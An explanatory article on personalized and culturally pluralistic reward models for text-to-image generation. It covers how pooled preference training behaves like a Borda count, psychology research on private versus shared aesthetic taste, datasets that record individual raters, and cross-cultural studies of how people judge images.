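# Personalized and culturally pluralistic reward models for text-to-image generation

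## What an image reward model learns when people disagree

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written prompt. Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to existing pictures and fit a neural network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Some pictures have mangled hands or lack an object named in the prompt, and even among those without such flaws, people like some far more than others.

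A reward model takes a prompt and an image and returns a score meant to predict how much people will like the image as an answer to the prompt. Developers use these scores to rank image generators and also tune generators to produce images that score higher.

Image reward models are usually trained on people's choices between images. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected these choices through a web application. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and clicks the better one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and this repeats until the user changes the prompt. The training set contained 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 volunteers. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead used rankings by hired, trained annotators, who each ranked four to nine images per prompt. A ranking of k images contains up to k(k−1)/2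 pairs, so 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 comparisons. Both methods produce pairwise preferences, which record that a person chose one image over another for a given prompt.

### From choices to a score

The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, connects choices to scores. It assumes that the chance of choosing image A over image B depends only on the difference between their scores:

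$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r is an image's score for the given prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. The gap equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(P/(1−P)).

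Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it lowers the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

which is close to zero when the chosen image already scores much higher and grows when the model has the two the wrong way round. The usual test is pairwise accuracy: the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives its higher score to the image that the person chose. A coin toss gets 50%, unless the dataset allows ties. Kirstain and colleagues give half a point when either the user's label or the prediction is a tie, and on their test random guessing earns 56.8%.

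A pooled reward model learns one score for everybody from many people's choices. Early examples are ImageReward, PickScore (trained on Pick-a-Pic by Kirstain's team) and HPSv2, from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023). *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) moved to a vision-language model and 1.17 million comparisons, and *HPSv3++* (2026) reports a successor that raises pairwise accuracy on the HPSv3 test set from 76.9% to 86.7%.

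HPSv3 is still in use. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a paper on world models for physical AI, uses it to measure the quality of generated images. HPSv3++ bases its score on the prompt, the image, and the generator's capability and tuning progress, but not on who is viewing the image.

The simplest way to use a reward score is to generate a batch of images and keep the highest-scoring one. When Kirstain and colleagues did this with PickScore, human raters preferred the selected images to the generator's ordinary output in 71.4% of comparisons. Xu and colleagues instead tuned the generator by sending the reward's gradient back through a late denoising step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it does not resolve disagreement between people. Dang, Singh and colleagues point out in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of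 Diffusion Models* that standard DPO assumes all users have the same preferences.

Before it was applied to taste, "personalization" in this field meant making a generator able to depict a particular subject. DreamBooth, for instance, does this from a few photographs of a specific dog or face. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, distinguish this personalization of content from personalization of taste, which concerns how a picture looks, feels and is composed. Two people who want a picture of the same dog may still disagree about the lighting. From here on, "personalization" refers only to taste.

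### Sixty people against forty

Suppose a generator shows 100 people a saturated and a muted version of the same scene for the same prompt. Sixty people prefer the saturated version and forty prefer the muted one. Everyone has a firm preference but occasionally makes a mistake, so each person chooses the version they prefer with probability 0.9.

Suppose 60% of people choose the more saturated of two images with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose it with probability 0.1. When their choices are pooled, the saturated image wins with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed rate, so a reward model trained on the pooled choices learns a reward gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Each person's own gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in favor of the saturated image for the first group and against it for the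 second. The pooled model therefore learns a weak preference for saturation that nobody in the population has.

The pooled reward always picks the saturated image, because the learned gap of 0.32 is above zero, and it is right 58% of the time. A separate reward for each user is right 90% of the time, the best possible given the slips. The 58% average combines 90% accuracy for the sixty who prefer the saturated image with 10% for the forty who don't. A generator that picks the top-scoring image will give the forty the wrong picture every time, even though the learned gap is small, because the size of the gap doesn't affect which image scores highest.

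More data will not help. The pooled model's average loss per pair settles at about 0.68, just below the 0.69 of random guessing, while a separate reward for each user brings it down to 0.33. An engineer who looked only at the pooled loss would wrongly conclude that people hardly care about saturation.

### A vote that nobody called

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the general version of this problem. It defines "hidden context" as any information that affects people's judgements but isn't given to the reward model, most obviously the annotator's identity. Its examples come from chatbots, but it proves for any finite set of alternatives that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks them by their Borda count. The Borda count of an image is the average probability that it beats another image from the set when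 a randomly drawn person judges the pair.

With two images, this amounts to following the pooled majority of choices. With three, it can depart from the majority. Suppose the example also includes a monochrome version. The sixty rank saturated over muted over monochrome, the forty rank muted over monochrome over saturated, and everyone follows their own ranking nine times in ten on each pair.

| Image | Against saturated | Against muted | Against monochrome | Average |
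|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | – | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Muted | 42% | – | 90% | 66% |
| Monochrome | 42% | 10% | – | 26% |

The pooled reward now ranks the muted image first, even though nobody has changed their mind and the saturated image still beats each rival head to head. The only change is the addition of an image that is nobody's favourite. In voting theory, an option that beats every other one head to head is a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select it among the known defects that preference-trained models inherit from Borda. A pooled reward therefore doesn't always give the majority what it wants, because the winner depends partly on which other images the dataset's builders happened to include.

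Under the Borda rule, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the sixty falsely ranked the muted image below the monochrome one, the muted image's average would fall to 42% and the saturated image would win again.

Most information about strength of feeling is also lost. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count works like a percentile, because it averages where an alternative stands within each person's own range of liking. A passionate dislike therefore counts for little more than a firm one. If the forty people in the two-image example now choose muted with probability 0.99, the gap between their scores for the two images rises to about 4.6. If scores are comparable between people, the average gap across all 100 is then about 0.5 in favour of muted, yet the pooled choice rate still favours saturated, at 54%. It is debatable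 whether this is a fault, since a rule that follows intensity gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, a danger that Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn about. They also prove that when context is hidden, no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average liking from comparisons alone.

They also show that pooling produces the same ranking as average liking if people's variation around that average is independent and follows the same distribution for every alternative, given a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Random slips can fit that description, but a stable taste for muted colour does not, because it raises the same person's liking for some images and lowers it for others.

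The theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, but image datasets satisfy neither condition. In Pick-a-Pic, the image a user just preferred stays on screen for the next comparison, so the pairs depend on earlier choices. One can therefore claim only that PickScore and HPSv3 learn something like a Borda count.

### What the datasets do with disagreement

Builders of recent datasets have also removed much of the disagreement before training. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair and kept for training the pairs on which confidence between annotators exceeded 95%, though they did not apply this check to choices collected from users of the image service Midjourney. They hired only annotators who matched professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 reference pairs. The saturated and muted images in the example above split people 58 to 42, so such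 a pair would seldom pass this kind of filter. The resulting reward would learn about saturation only from pairs on which nearly everyone agreed.

*HPSv3++* describes a filter that was stricter in practice. Two automated judges, a vision-language model and the earlier HPSv3, checked each human label, and the team discarded a label when both disagreed with it. The paper calls this criterion conservative, but it removed nearly three in ten of the human judgements on aesthetic quality, leaving 117,000 of about 164,000. Many of the discarded labels were surely careless clicks, but some may have been considered judgements by people whose taste differs from the average that HPSv3 had already learned, and the procedure cannot tell the two apart. The test pairs come from the same filtered set, so it is hard to interpret the reported 79.1% accuracy on aesthetics as accuracy in predicting the preferences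 of people in general.

HPSv3 could register disagreement because it predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score, where older models predict one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose almost the same design for chatbots, and in their experiments the spread revealed that a dataset mixed two conflicting standards of judgement. The main difference is that Ma and colleagues, who developed HPSv3, interpret the spread as uncertainty or error in the annotators' labels.

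In the HPSv2 study, one annotator's choice predicted another's 78.1% of the time, and the model predicted an annotator's choice 83.3% of the time. Wu and colleagues explain that a model trained on many annotators learns their average preference, which can predict a person's choice better than another individual does. That would be true whether annotators differ by accident or by taste, so the accuracy figures don't settle which it is. Annotators agreed 93% of the time when one generator was far better than the other, but as little as 62% when the generators were of similar quality. Disagreement will probably matter more as generators improve and fewer pairs contain an obviously bad image.

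PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts, but this result is similarly ambiguous. The experts were friends and colleagues of the research team who were guessing the choices of strangers. Kirstain and colleagues stress that the experts didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. Some of what looks like personal taste may therefore reflect what the user intended the image to show.

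Maerten and colleagues make a more direct comparison, using images with ratings from about 15 people each. HPSv3's ordering of a pair matched the average rating 67.7% of the time and an individual user's rating 64.3% of the time. The drop is in the direction that the 60/40 example predicts, but it is far smaller than the example's gap between 58% and 90%. The example is deliberately stark, with one stylistic choice, two opposed camps and few slips, while real pairs also differ in quality, on which people often agree.

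Very different populations can produce the same pooled choices. If 100 users were all nearly indifferent and each chose the saturated image 58% of the time, the pooled reward would learn the same gap of 0.32 as before, but this time the gap would be correct for each user. Knowing who the user is would then add nothing, whereas in the original example it would add 32 points of accuracy. If the sixty users in that example all lived in one country and the forty in another, a country label would do as well as a long record of each person's choices.

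When two people rank the same images differently, the cause may be noise, stable personal taste, or a difference between the groups they belong to. A pooled score cannot distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires repeated judgements with the judge's identity attached, which some of the pooled data include. Pick-a-Pic has user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses them to regroup the dataset's choices into individual histories.

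## How much of image taste is individual, and which datasets record it

Psychologists had to separate taste from noise well before image generators existed, mostly in research on faces. By the early 2000s most of them held that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that their evidence could not support this. It usually consisted of a high Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that estimates how well the average ratings from one panel of judges would correlate with those from another panel of the same size. Averages settle down as a panel grows, even if its members hardly agree with each other. When any two judges correlate at r, a panel of n judges has

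$$\alpha = \frac{n r}{1 + (n-1) r}$$

so 80 judges who correlate at a mere 0.10 reach an alpha of 0.90.

*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports that, for the same set of images, average beauty ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, while two individual participants' ratings correlated at 0.40 on average. A reward model trained on pooled ratings could therefore predict average ratings almost perfectly and still predict any one person's ratings poorly.

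### Separating private taste from noise

Low agreement between two people doesn't prove that their tastes differ, because the same person's ratings also vary from one occasion to the next. Hönekopp imagines an experiment in which two judges' ratings correlate at 0.40, and each judge's own ratings from two occasions also correlate at 0.40. The judges would then share all of their stable taste, and their disagreements would be noise.

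To find out how much is which, researchers have every judge rate every image at least twice and then describe each rating as a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{overall average} + \text{image} + \text{judge} + (\text{judge} \times \text{image}) + \text{error}$$

The image term is an image's average rating minus the overall average. It varies a lot between images only if judges agree to some extent about which images are good, so its variance measures shared taste. The judge term is how generous or harsh a judge is overall. The judge × image term is a judge's consistent deviation from the rating the other terms predict for an image, and its variance measures private taste.

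In Hönekopp's illustration, three faces have average ratings of 3, 4 and 5, but a judge named Anne rates them 3, 4 and 7 every time she sees them. Her consistent 7 shows a private liking for the third face. If she had given it a 7 once and a 5 the next time, the extra two points would probably have been noise. An experiment therefore needs several judges for each image to establish an average, and repeated ratings by the same judge to distinguish individual taste from noise.

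Hönekopp's "beholder index" is the private share of the stable variance, with noise left out:

$$b = \frac{V_{\text{private}}}{V_{\text{private}} + V_{\text{shared}}}$$

An index of 0 means that all stable taste is shared, and an index of 1 means that all of it is private.

Suppose each judge's ratings of a set of images have a variance of 1. Two different judges correlate at 0.30, and a judge's ratings from two occasions correlate at 0.70. Only shared taste can make different judges agree, so the shared variance is 0.30. Shared and private taste both make a judge's ratings consistent across occasions, so together they account for 0.70, which leaves 0.40 for private taste and 0.30 for noise. The index is 0.40/0.70, or 0.57. If a judge's two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.40, and different judges still correlated at 0.30, the private variance would be 0.10 and the index 0.25. In Hönekopp's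 first experiment, the two correlations were about 0.40 and 0.74, so this shortcut gives an index of 0.46, close to the 0.49 from his full analysis of variance.

The judge term is harder to interpret, because a judge who rates those three faces 1, 2 and 3 may use the scale harshly or may find all three less attractive than other people do. Hönekopp therefore calculates a second index that adds the judge term to private taste, and it is always higher than the first. He also found that people looked longer at faces they found attractive, and that judges who gave higher ratings overall tended to look longer, which is some evidence that the differences between judges are partly real. The first index is the relevant one for a reward model that only has to choose between two images, because adding the same amount to all of a person's ratings doesn't change which image that person prefers.

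### Faces, buildings and abstract paintings

Hönekopp ran three experiments in which judges rated photographs of faces on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same procedure to compare faces with abstract art. Their 95 participants, all women and mostly psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract paintings. The table gives each part's share of the total variance. For Leder's study, it covers only the participants who judged by their own taste.

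| Images | Shared taste | Private taste | Judge's average | Error | Beholder index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White faces, 31 judges (Hönekopp) | 34% | 33% | 13% | 18% | 0.49 |
| Faces and judges of three races (Hönekopp) | 26% | 33% | 15% | 22% | 0.56 |
| White faces, 100 students (Hönekopp) | 33% | 26% | 19% | 19% | 0.44 |
| Men's faces (Leder) | 45% | 26% | 10% | 18% | 0.36 |
| Abstract paintings (Leder) | 16% | 47% | 13% | 23% | 0.74 |

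Hönekopp designed his second experiment to raise the index, using equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, with judges from the same three groups. Judges rated faces of their own race slightly higher (3.5 against 3.3), but the index rose by only 0.07.

The choice of images made a much bigger difference. Hönekopp recalculated the index for all three experiments, separating faces with middling average ratings from faces at the two extremes. It was 0.84 for the middling faces and 0.35 for the extremes. Private variance was almost the same in both sets, at 0.64 and 0.68, but shared variance was only 0.13 for the middling faces, compared with 1.26 for the extremes. The index was higher for the middling faces because people had less to agree about without the obviously attractive and unattractive ones.

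How much of image taste is individual depends on how much the images differ in general appeal, which the researcher controls, so no single number applies to every study. Two outputs of one good generator for the same prompt probably differ little in general appeal, like Hönekopp's middling faces, which would explain why annotators in the HPSv2 study agreed so much less when the generators were of similar quality.

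Leder and colleagues guarded against this effect by running pre-studies and picking paintings and faces that covered a wide range of liking. The choice of images is also unlikely to explain the gap they found, because private variance was about twice as large for paintings as for faces (1.34 against 0.68), and in Hönekopp's data the choice of images barely changed private variance. But Leder and colleagues did not test the difference for statistical significance, because they considered the usual standard errors inadequate for variance estimates.

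They also asked about half of the participants to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as other people would. The index fell from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces and from 0.74 to 0.68 for paintings. This group's average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the own-taste group for faces, but only 0.64 for paintings. People have a good idea of which faces others find attractive, but are much worse at judging what abstract art others like. The wording of a question can therefore shift the balance between shared and private taste in the ratings, which matters when annotators are asked to rate "quality" and a dataset's users interpret this as "liking".

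*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared people's taste in faces, natural landscapes, building exteriors, interiors and artworks. In the first experiment, a separate group judged each kind of image, and participants largely agreed about faces and landscapes but had strongly individual preferences for buildings and art. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) puts the agreement between observers at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors. They again agreed more about landscapes, but they were equally consistent with themselves for both, so careless judgments of buildings can't explain the difference.

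The pattern found in ratings also appeared in a task where people pressed keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' announcement *Beautiful nature* (2018). Taste was again most shared for faces, followed by landscapes, and little shared for architecture or art. Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree more about faces and landscapes because judgements about them have consequences in daily life, but the announcement says the cause is unclear.

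Films show a similar difference. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* used visual features to predict how beautiful viewers found a film from moment to moment. Models trained on some viewers also predicted the ratings of others, but less well for *Loving Vincent*, an animation made from oil paintings, than for the documentary *Home*.

Shared taste in these studies means taste shared by the particular judges, and it need not be universal. Chamberlain warns that even very reliable preferences can come from a common upbringing or exposure. She cites an experiment in which adults and four-year-olds both paid attention to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. A panel of students from one city might share many preferences that people elsewhere do not.

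### From private taste to taste that a model can learn

*Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* reports that this research commonly finds individual differences explain at least half the variance in aesthetic judgement. Not all of that variance is useful for a personalized reward model, which has to score images that nobody has rated yet and so needs private taste that carries over from one image to the next. Someone may love a painting because it hung in her grandmother's kitchen. The beholder index counts that liking as private taste because it is stable, but it may not help predict how much she will like any other painting.

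Individual taste in images is at least partly consistent. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) analysed LAPIS, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100 for 11,723 artworks, using the 553 people who had each rated at least 100 works. The residual, the part that average ratings don't explain, made up 62% of the variance. The study then measured each person's preference for abstract over figurative art separately on two halves of the works, with no image in both. The two measurements correlated at 0.96. A reward model could use this kind of general preference.

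The 62% for LAPIS includes both private taste and noise. In Leder's data for abstract paintings, the two together made up 69% of the variance, and about two thirds of that was taste. If LAPIS has a similar mix, private taste accounts for roughly 40% of its variance, but this is a rough guess because LAPIS also contains figurative art and used a different scale. For AADB, a set of photographs, the same analysis gave a residual of 46%, equal to the share explained by the images' average ratings, so the beholder index for those photographs could not exceed 0.5 even if there were no noise.

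Hönekopp and Leder waited only a week between ratings, so their results can't show how long a learned taste stays valid. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, had people of different ages rank paintings and photographs of faces and landscapes. Preferences were most stable in early to middle adulthood and less stable in younger and older people. Because the study compared different people at one time, it can't show how one person's taste changes with age, but it suggests that a record of past choices will be less dependable for some users than for others.

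### Who departs from the average

Pooling also serves some people less well than others. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, about 80% of participants had a moderate correlation with the rest, between 0.2 and 0.5. About 15% were above that range and 5% below it, including a few with negative correlations. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* uses the term "taste-typicality" for a similar measure, the correlation between one person's ratings and everyone else's average ratings. A pooled reward suits people with high taste-typicality, who would gain little from a personal one.

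If a few known traits could identify people with less typical taste, a developer would not need a long history of their choices. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025) looked for such traits in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*. They compared the score distributions of different groups of raters, using measures such as the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into another. They found that education and experience with photography and art were the key factors in aesthetic differences. Ratings were also more subjective for artworks than for photographs, in line with Leder and Vessel.

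These associations don't establish cause, because people with more education may also differ from those with less in age, income or country, and any of these could explain the difference in taste. A gap between two groups is also weak evidence of how much people vary within each group. If art-school graduates like abstract work more on average but differ widely among themselves, the label "art-school graduate" will improve predictions only slightly.

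Chen and colleagues also varied the size and make-up of the groups whose ratings trained their models. This noticeably changed the performance of even the models that predict only the average score, so the "average taste" that a pooled reward learns depends on who rated the images. They also argue that it is easier to predict the average from individual ratings than the reverse. The average always lies between the individual ratings, so a model trained on those ratings can interpolate it, whereas a model trained only on averages must extrapolate how far each person differs from the average and in which direction. Keeping the raters' identities in a dataset is therefore useful even to a developer who only wants a pooled score.

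### Datasets that keep the judge's identity

Most image datasets discard those identities or have too few ratings per person to be useful. The table below lists the main exceptions. Most of its figures come from a comparison by Maerten and colleagues, whose own dataset, PAMELA, is in the last row. A dash means they mention no demographic fields for the dataset.

| Dataset | Year | Image source | Users | Ratings per image | Demographic fields |
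|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-AES | 2017 | Photographs | 210 | 5 | – |
| PARA | 2022 | Photographs | 438 | about 25 | Recorded, but not itemized |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 2023 | Several generators | about 5,000 | about 2 | – |
| PIP | 2024 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3,115 | 1 | – |
| LAPIS | 2025 | Artworks | about 550 | about 24 | Age, gender, nationality, education, interest in art |
| PAMELA | 2026 | FLUX.2 and Nano Banana | 205 | about 15 | Age, gender, nationality |

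The largest datasets of generated images have the fewest judges per image. PIP averages about 96 ratings per user, enough for a decent personal history, but no two users rated the same image. If one user scores higher than another, the cause may be their tastes, their use of the scale or the images themselves. FLICKR-AES, PARA and LAPIS have several judges per image, but none contains generated images. PIGBench has several judges for each generated image, but only about 400 images.

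Pick-a-Pic makes a user's taste hard to separate from their choice of subject, because users judge images for their own prompts. Suppose one user asks only for dragons and keeps choosing the darker image, while another asks only for wedding invitations and keeps choosing the paler one. The first user may like dark pictures in general, or may think darkness suits dragons and would choose pale invitations too. The data fit both explanations equally well. Both images in a pair answer the same prompt, so the subject can't directly favour one image, but it can determine which style looks right.

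A personalized reward model can test well without learning any individual's taste. Suppose one user asks for dragons and picks dark images, while another asks for invitations and picks pale ones. A model that has learned only that people in general prefer dark dragons and pale invitations would predict both users' choices well. The first user's dark choices may also reflect a single project, such as illustrating a horror story, and stop when the project ends.

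Collecting more choices this way would not solve the problem, because each user would still judge only images from their own prompts. An analyst could check whether users who wrote prompts on many subjects lean towards dark images across those subjects. A cleaner solution is to have several users judge the same images for the same prompts. If the dragon user and the invitation user still disagree about a picture of a forest, a difference in subject cannot be the reason.

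For PAMELA, Maerten and colleagues generated 5,077 images with FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, two generators from 2025, hoping that newer models would produce fewer visible flaws to distract the judges. Of these, 1,977 are artistic images with prompts from LAPIS. The other 3,100 are photorealistic, with prompts that the team wrote around themes such as architecture, food, products and cinematic scenes. The team varied style and content independently so that an analyst can distinguish a preference for a style from a preference for a subject. They checked all the images by hand and removed harmful ones.

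Users saw one image at a time with its prompt and rated it by moving a slider along a continuous scale with five labels from "bad" to "excellent". The instructions asked them to consider how beautiful the image was, how much they liked and preferred it, and how much they were drawn to it. After some practice trials, each user rated 365 images on average. The words "bad" and "excellent" may have led some users to think about quality as others would see it rather than their own liking. Leder's experiment suggests that this would make tastes look somewhat more alike than they are.

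The team collected about 75,000 ratings, then dropped some 5,000 so that no user would appear in both the validation set and the test set for unseen users. That left 69,904 ratings, just under 14 per image. The training data contain 156 users. Tests on seen users cover 82 of them with new images, while the test for unseen users covers 27 people who appear nowhere else in the data. A few people with unusual taste could considerably shift the result for a group this small.

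PAMELA's main weakness for measuring taste is that Maerten and colleagues report no repeated ratings. The data can show how much of the variance is shared, but they can't separate individual taste from noise in the rest. Noise also affects pairwise tests, because users of a slider rarely give two images exactly the same score. If someone rates one image 71 and another 69, a simple conversion records a preference for the first, though the difference may be noise. Maerten and colleagues treat differences below a threshold as ties, but without repeated ratings, the right threshold for each user can't be measured directly.

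When people judge images from prompts they did not write, their ratings also leave out much of the appeal of personally meaningful subjects. On the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers describe an experiment in which they surveyed participants about their memories and identities, found matching photographs, and used an AI algorithm to turn these into "paintings". A few weeks later, participants consistently rated the pictures made for them higher. People who generate their own images usually choose subjects that mean something to them. PAMELA can therefore show how a user likes pictures to look, but it probably misses much of what that user would enjoy in a picture of their own holiday.

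PAMELA's demographic data are also thin. The three fields leave out education and experience with art and photography, the traits Chen and colleagues found most important. They include nationality, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many users came from each country, so readers can't tell whether the disagreements in the dataset are mostly between people from different cultures or from the same one.

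## Do cultures judge images differently?

A nationality field can improve a reward model only if people from different countries judge the same image differently. Their judgments may concern whether the image is beautiful, accurate or offensive. Suppose someone asks a generator for a Hindu wedding and gets a couple in soft evening light, with no priest or sacred fire. A Polish viewer might notice only the light, while an Indian viewer might find the picture beautiful but inaccurate. Another Indian viewer might forgive the missing fire but take offence at how the picture portrays the guests.

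These judgements call for different remedies. Anyone who knows such weddings can point out the missing fire, and correcting the generator's knowledge would satisfy most viewers. But nobody can settle for everyone else whether soft light is attractive. The evidence on beauty comes mostly from psychologists, who showed people rectangles, curves and photographs. The cross-cultural studies of generated images discussed below deal mainly with correctness or harm.

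### Rectangles, curves and colours

*Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (Lee, Van Geert et al., 2025) reports 401,403 ratings from 4,835 people in ten countries. The researchers ran separate experiments for rectangles, curved lines and pairs of colours, plus two for music. Each participant rated 80 items for pleasantness from 1 to 7. A program generated every item at random, for example by picking a rectangle's width and height between 20 and 60 pixels. This let the team map how much people in each country liked every combination of width and height, without relying on shapes that Western researchers had chosen in advance.

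They then correlated the maps between countries. They also reduced each map to the relation between its two parts, such as a rectangle's proportions or the distance between two hues, and correlated the reduced maps.

| What people rated | Correlation between countries, whole map | Correlation between countries, relation only |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Curved lines | 0.77 | 0.80 |
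| Pairs of colours | 0.84 | 0.46 |

The two figures for colours differ because most countries like bluish pairs and dislike dark sandy ones, however the colours are paired, but agree much less on how far apart two hues should be. Only American and French participants clearly liked complementary colours, which designers traditionally consider harmonious. In the other experiments, Japanese participants liked straight lines, which the French liked least, and South Koreans favoured rectangles with proportions of 4:3 and 3:2, which are common in visual media. No country showed a peak at the golden ratio.

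Each map averages the ratings of about a hundred people, so two countries can have similar maps even when people within each country disagree widely. Cronbach's alpha can likewise be high despite such disagreement. A correlation of 0.84 therefore doesn't by itself show that taste is nearly universal.

A low correlation is hard to interpret too, because noise in the two maps pulls it down:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

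If each map had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.77 would be measured as 0.46. Lee and colleagues therefore also correlated random halves of each country's data to show how much noise each experiment contained.

Everyone in the Lee study was born in the country where they lived, but they all belonged to online survey panels, and people who spend time online see many of the same pictures. *Preference for Curved Contours Across Cultures* (Gómez-Puerto, Rosselló and colleagues, 2017) tested 20 psychology students in Mallorca, 23 indigenous Chontal people from small towns in Oaxaca, Mexico, and 13 people in Bawku, a town in northern Ghana. Participants saw two photographs of the same kind of object for 80 milliseconds, one with curved contours and one with sharp angles, and picked one. To avoid translating a word such as "prefer", the researchers made the chosen photograph reappear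 larger, as if it had come closer.

The Spanish participants chose the curved object 59% of the time, the Mexicans 55% and the Ghanaians 58%. All three rates were significantly above chance, and they didn't differ significantly from each other. This is decent evidence that all three groups lean slightly towards curves, but only weak evidence that they lean equally strongly, because samples this small could easily miss a difference of several points. As in the earlier example of sixty people against forty, where the saturated image also got 58%, such a rate could come from a mild preference in everyone or from opposed preferences in two groups of unequal size.

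Gómez-Puerto and colleagues also distinguish between caring about the same feature and preferring the same amount of it. They cite a 1995 study by Uduehi in which regularity influenced both Americans and Nigerians, but the Americans preferred regular forms and the Nigerians tended to prefer irregular ones. Pooling the two groups' choices to train a reward model would be especially harmful here, because their preferences on regularity would partly cancel out.

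### Composition and familiar objects

Some evidence for a cultural difference comes from portraits. In 2008, Masuda, Gonzalez, Kwan and Nisbett compared East Asian and Western artworks in museum collections, then had people from both regions draw landscapes and photograph a model. Gonzalez reports in *Culture and aesthetic preference* that Japanese participants zoomed out to show the model in a setting, while Americans zoomed in on the face. The textbook chapter *Culture and Vision* describes the same contrast between Americans and participants from China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Masuda, Wang and colleagues (2012) place such findings within a broader theory that contrasts holistic thought in East Asia with analytic thought in North America.

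Only the last of the 2008 experiments tested which finished portraits people liked, and the team concluded that the cultural difference extended to these preferences. The other two tested what people make, which also depends on what they have learned a portrait is for. Gonzalez's summary gives the direction of the difference but not its size, and many Americans could still like wide shots even if the averages differ. Still, culture could plausibly matter for the composition of generated images, since portrait prompts seldom specify how much of the room to include and leave that to the generator.

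Lee and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Taylor, Clifford and Franklin as having observed notable cross-cultural differences in colour preference. They suggest that colours may carry different meanings in different places, such as an association with status. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the shared liking for blue in their own data, because their test varied only hue and held lightness and colour intensity fixed.

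Zaino, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022), in *Culture-to-Culture Image Translation and User Evaluation*, tested whether people prefer images that look culturally familiar. They used a neural network to restyle photographs of household objects, changing features such as colour, material and pattern to make the objects look as if they came from another culture. They then asked Italians whether they preferred the European-looking versions. The answers depended on individual taste, so the researchers concluded only that some people will prefer images adapted to their own background. A system that knew only that a user was Italian would therefore sometimes show a European-looking lamp to someone who would prefer a Moroccan one.

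### Does the picture get the culture right?

Two studies, each covering ten countries, concern the correctness of generated images. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn descriptions of customs from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource, into 983 short prompts about such things as greetings, religion and family life. Local annotators removed prompts that didn't reflect their culture. Four generators then produced 3,637 images, and three annotators from the relevant country rated each one. Almost all annotators had been born in that country, held its nationality, had spent most of their childhood there and still lived there. The team waived the current-residence requirement for China to find enough people.

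The annotators marked down the match between image and prompt in 44% of ratings. In 68% of these cases, they said that something stated in the prompt was missing or wrong. In 49%, they said this of something the culture implied, like the sacred fire at the wedding. Some ratings had both faults. These cases make up about 30% and 22% of all ratings. The abstract gives only the 68% and 49% figures, so a reader could wrongly conclude that generators miss two thirds of what people ask for.

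Even on a question of fact, compatriots often gave different scores. Two Polish annotators looked at a family passing round a platter of pierogi and both objected that the dumplings were not pierogi, but one gave the image 0 and the other 0.5. Nayak and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

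Agreement among people from the same country was 0.32 for the match with the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. At 0.36, they disagree about an image 64% as much as they would if the ratings were shuffled at random. Some of this disagreement is noise, but much of it could reflect differences between people who share a nationality.

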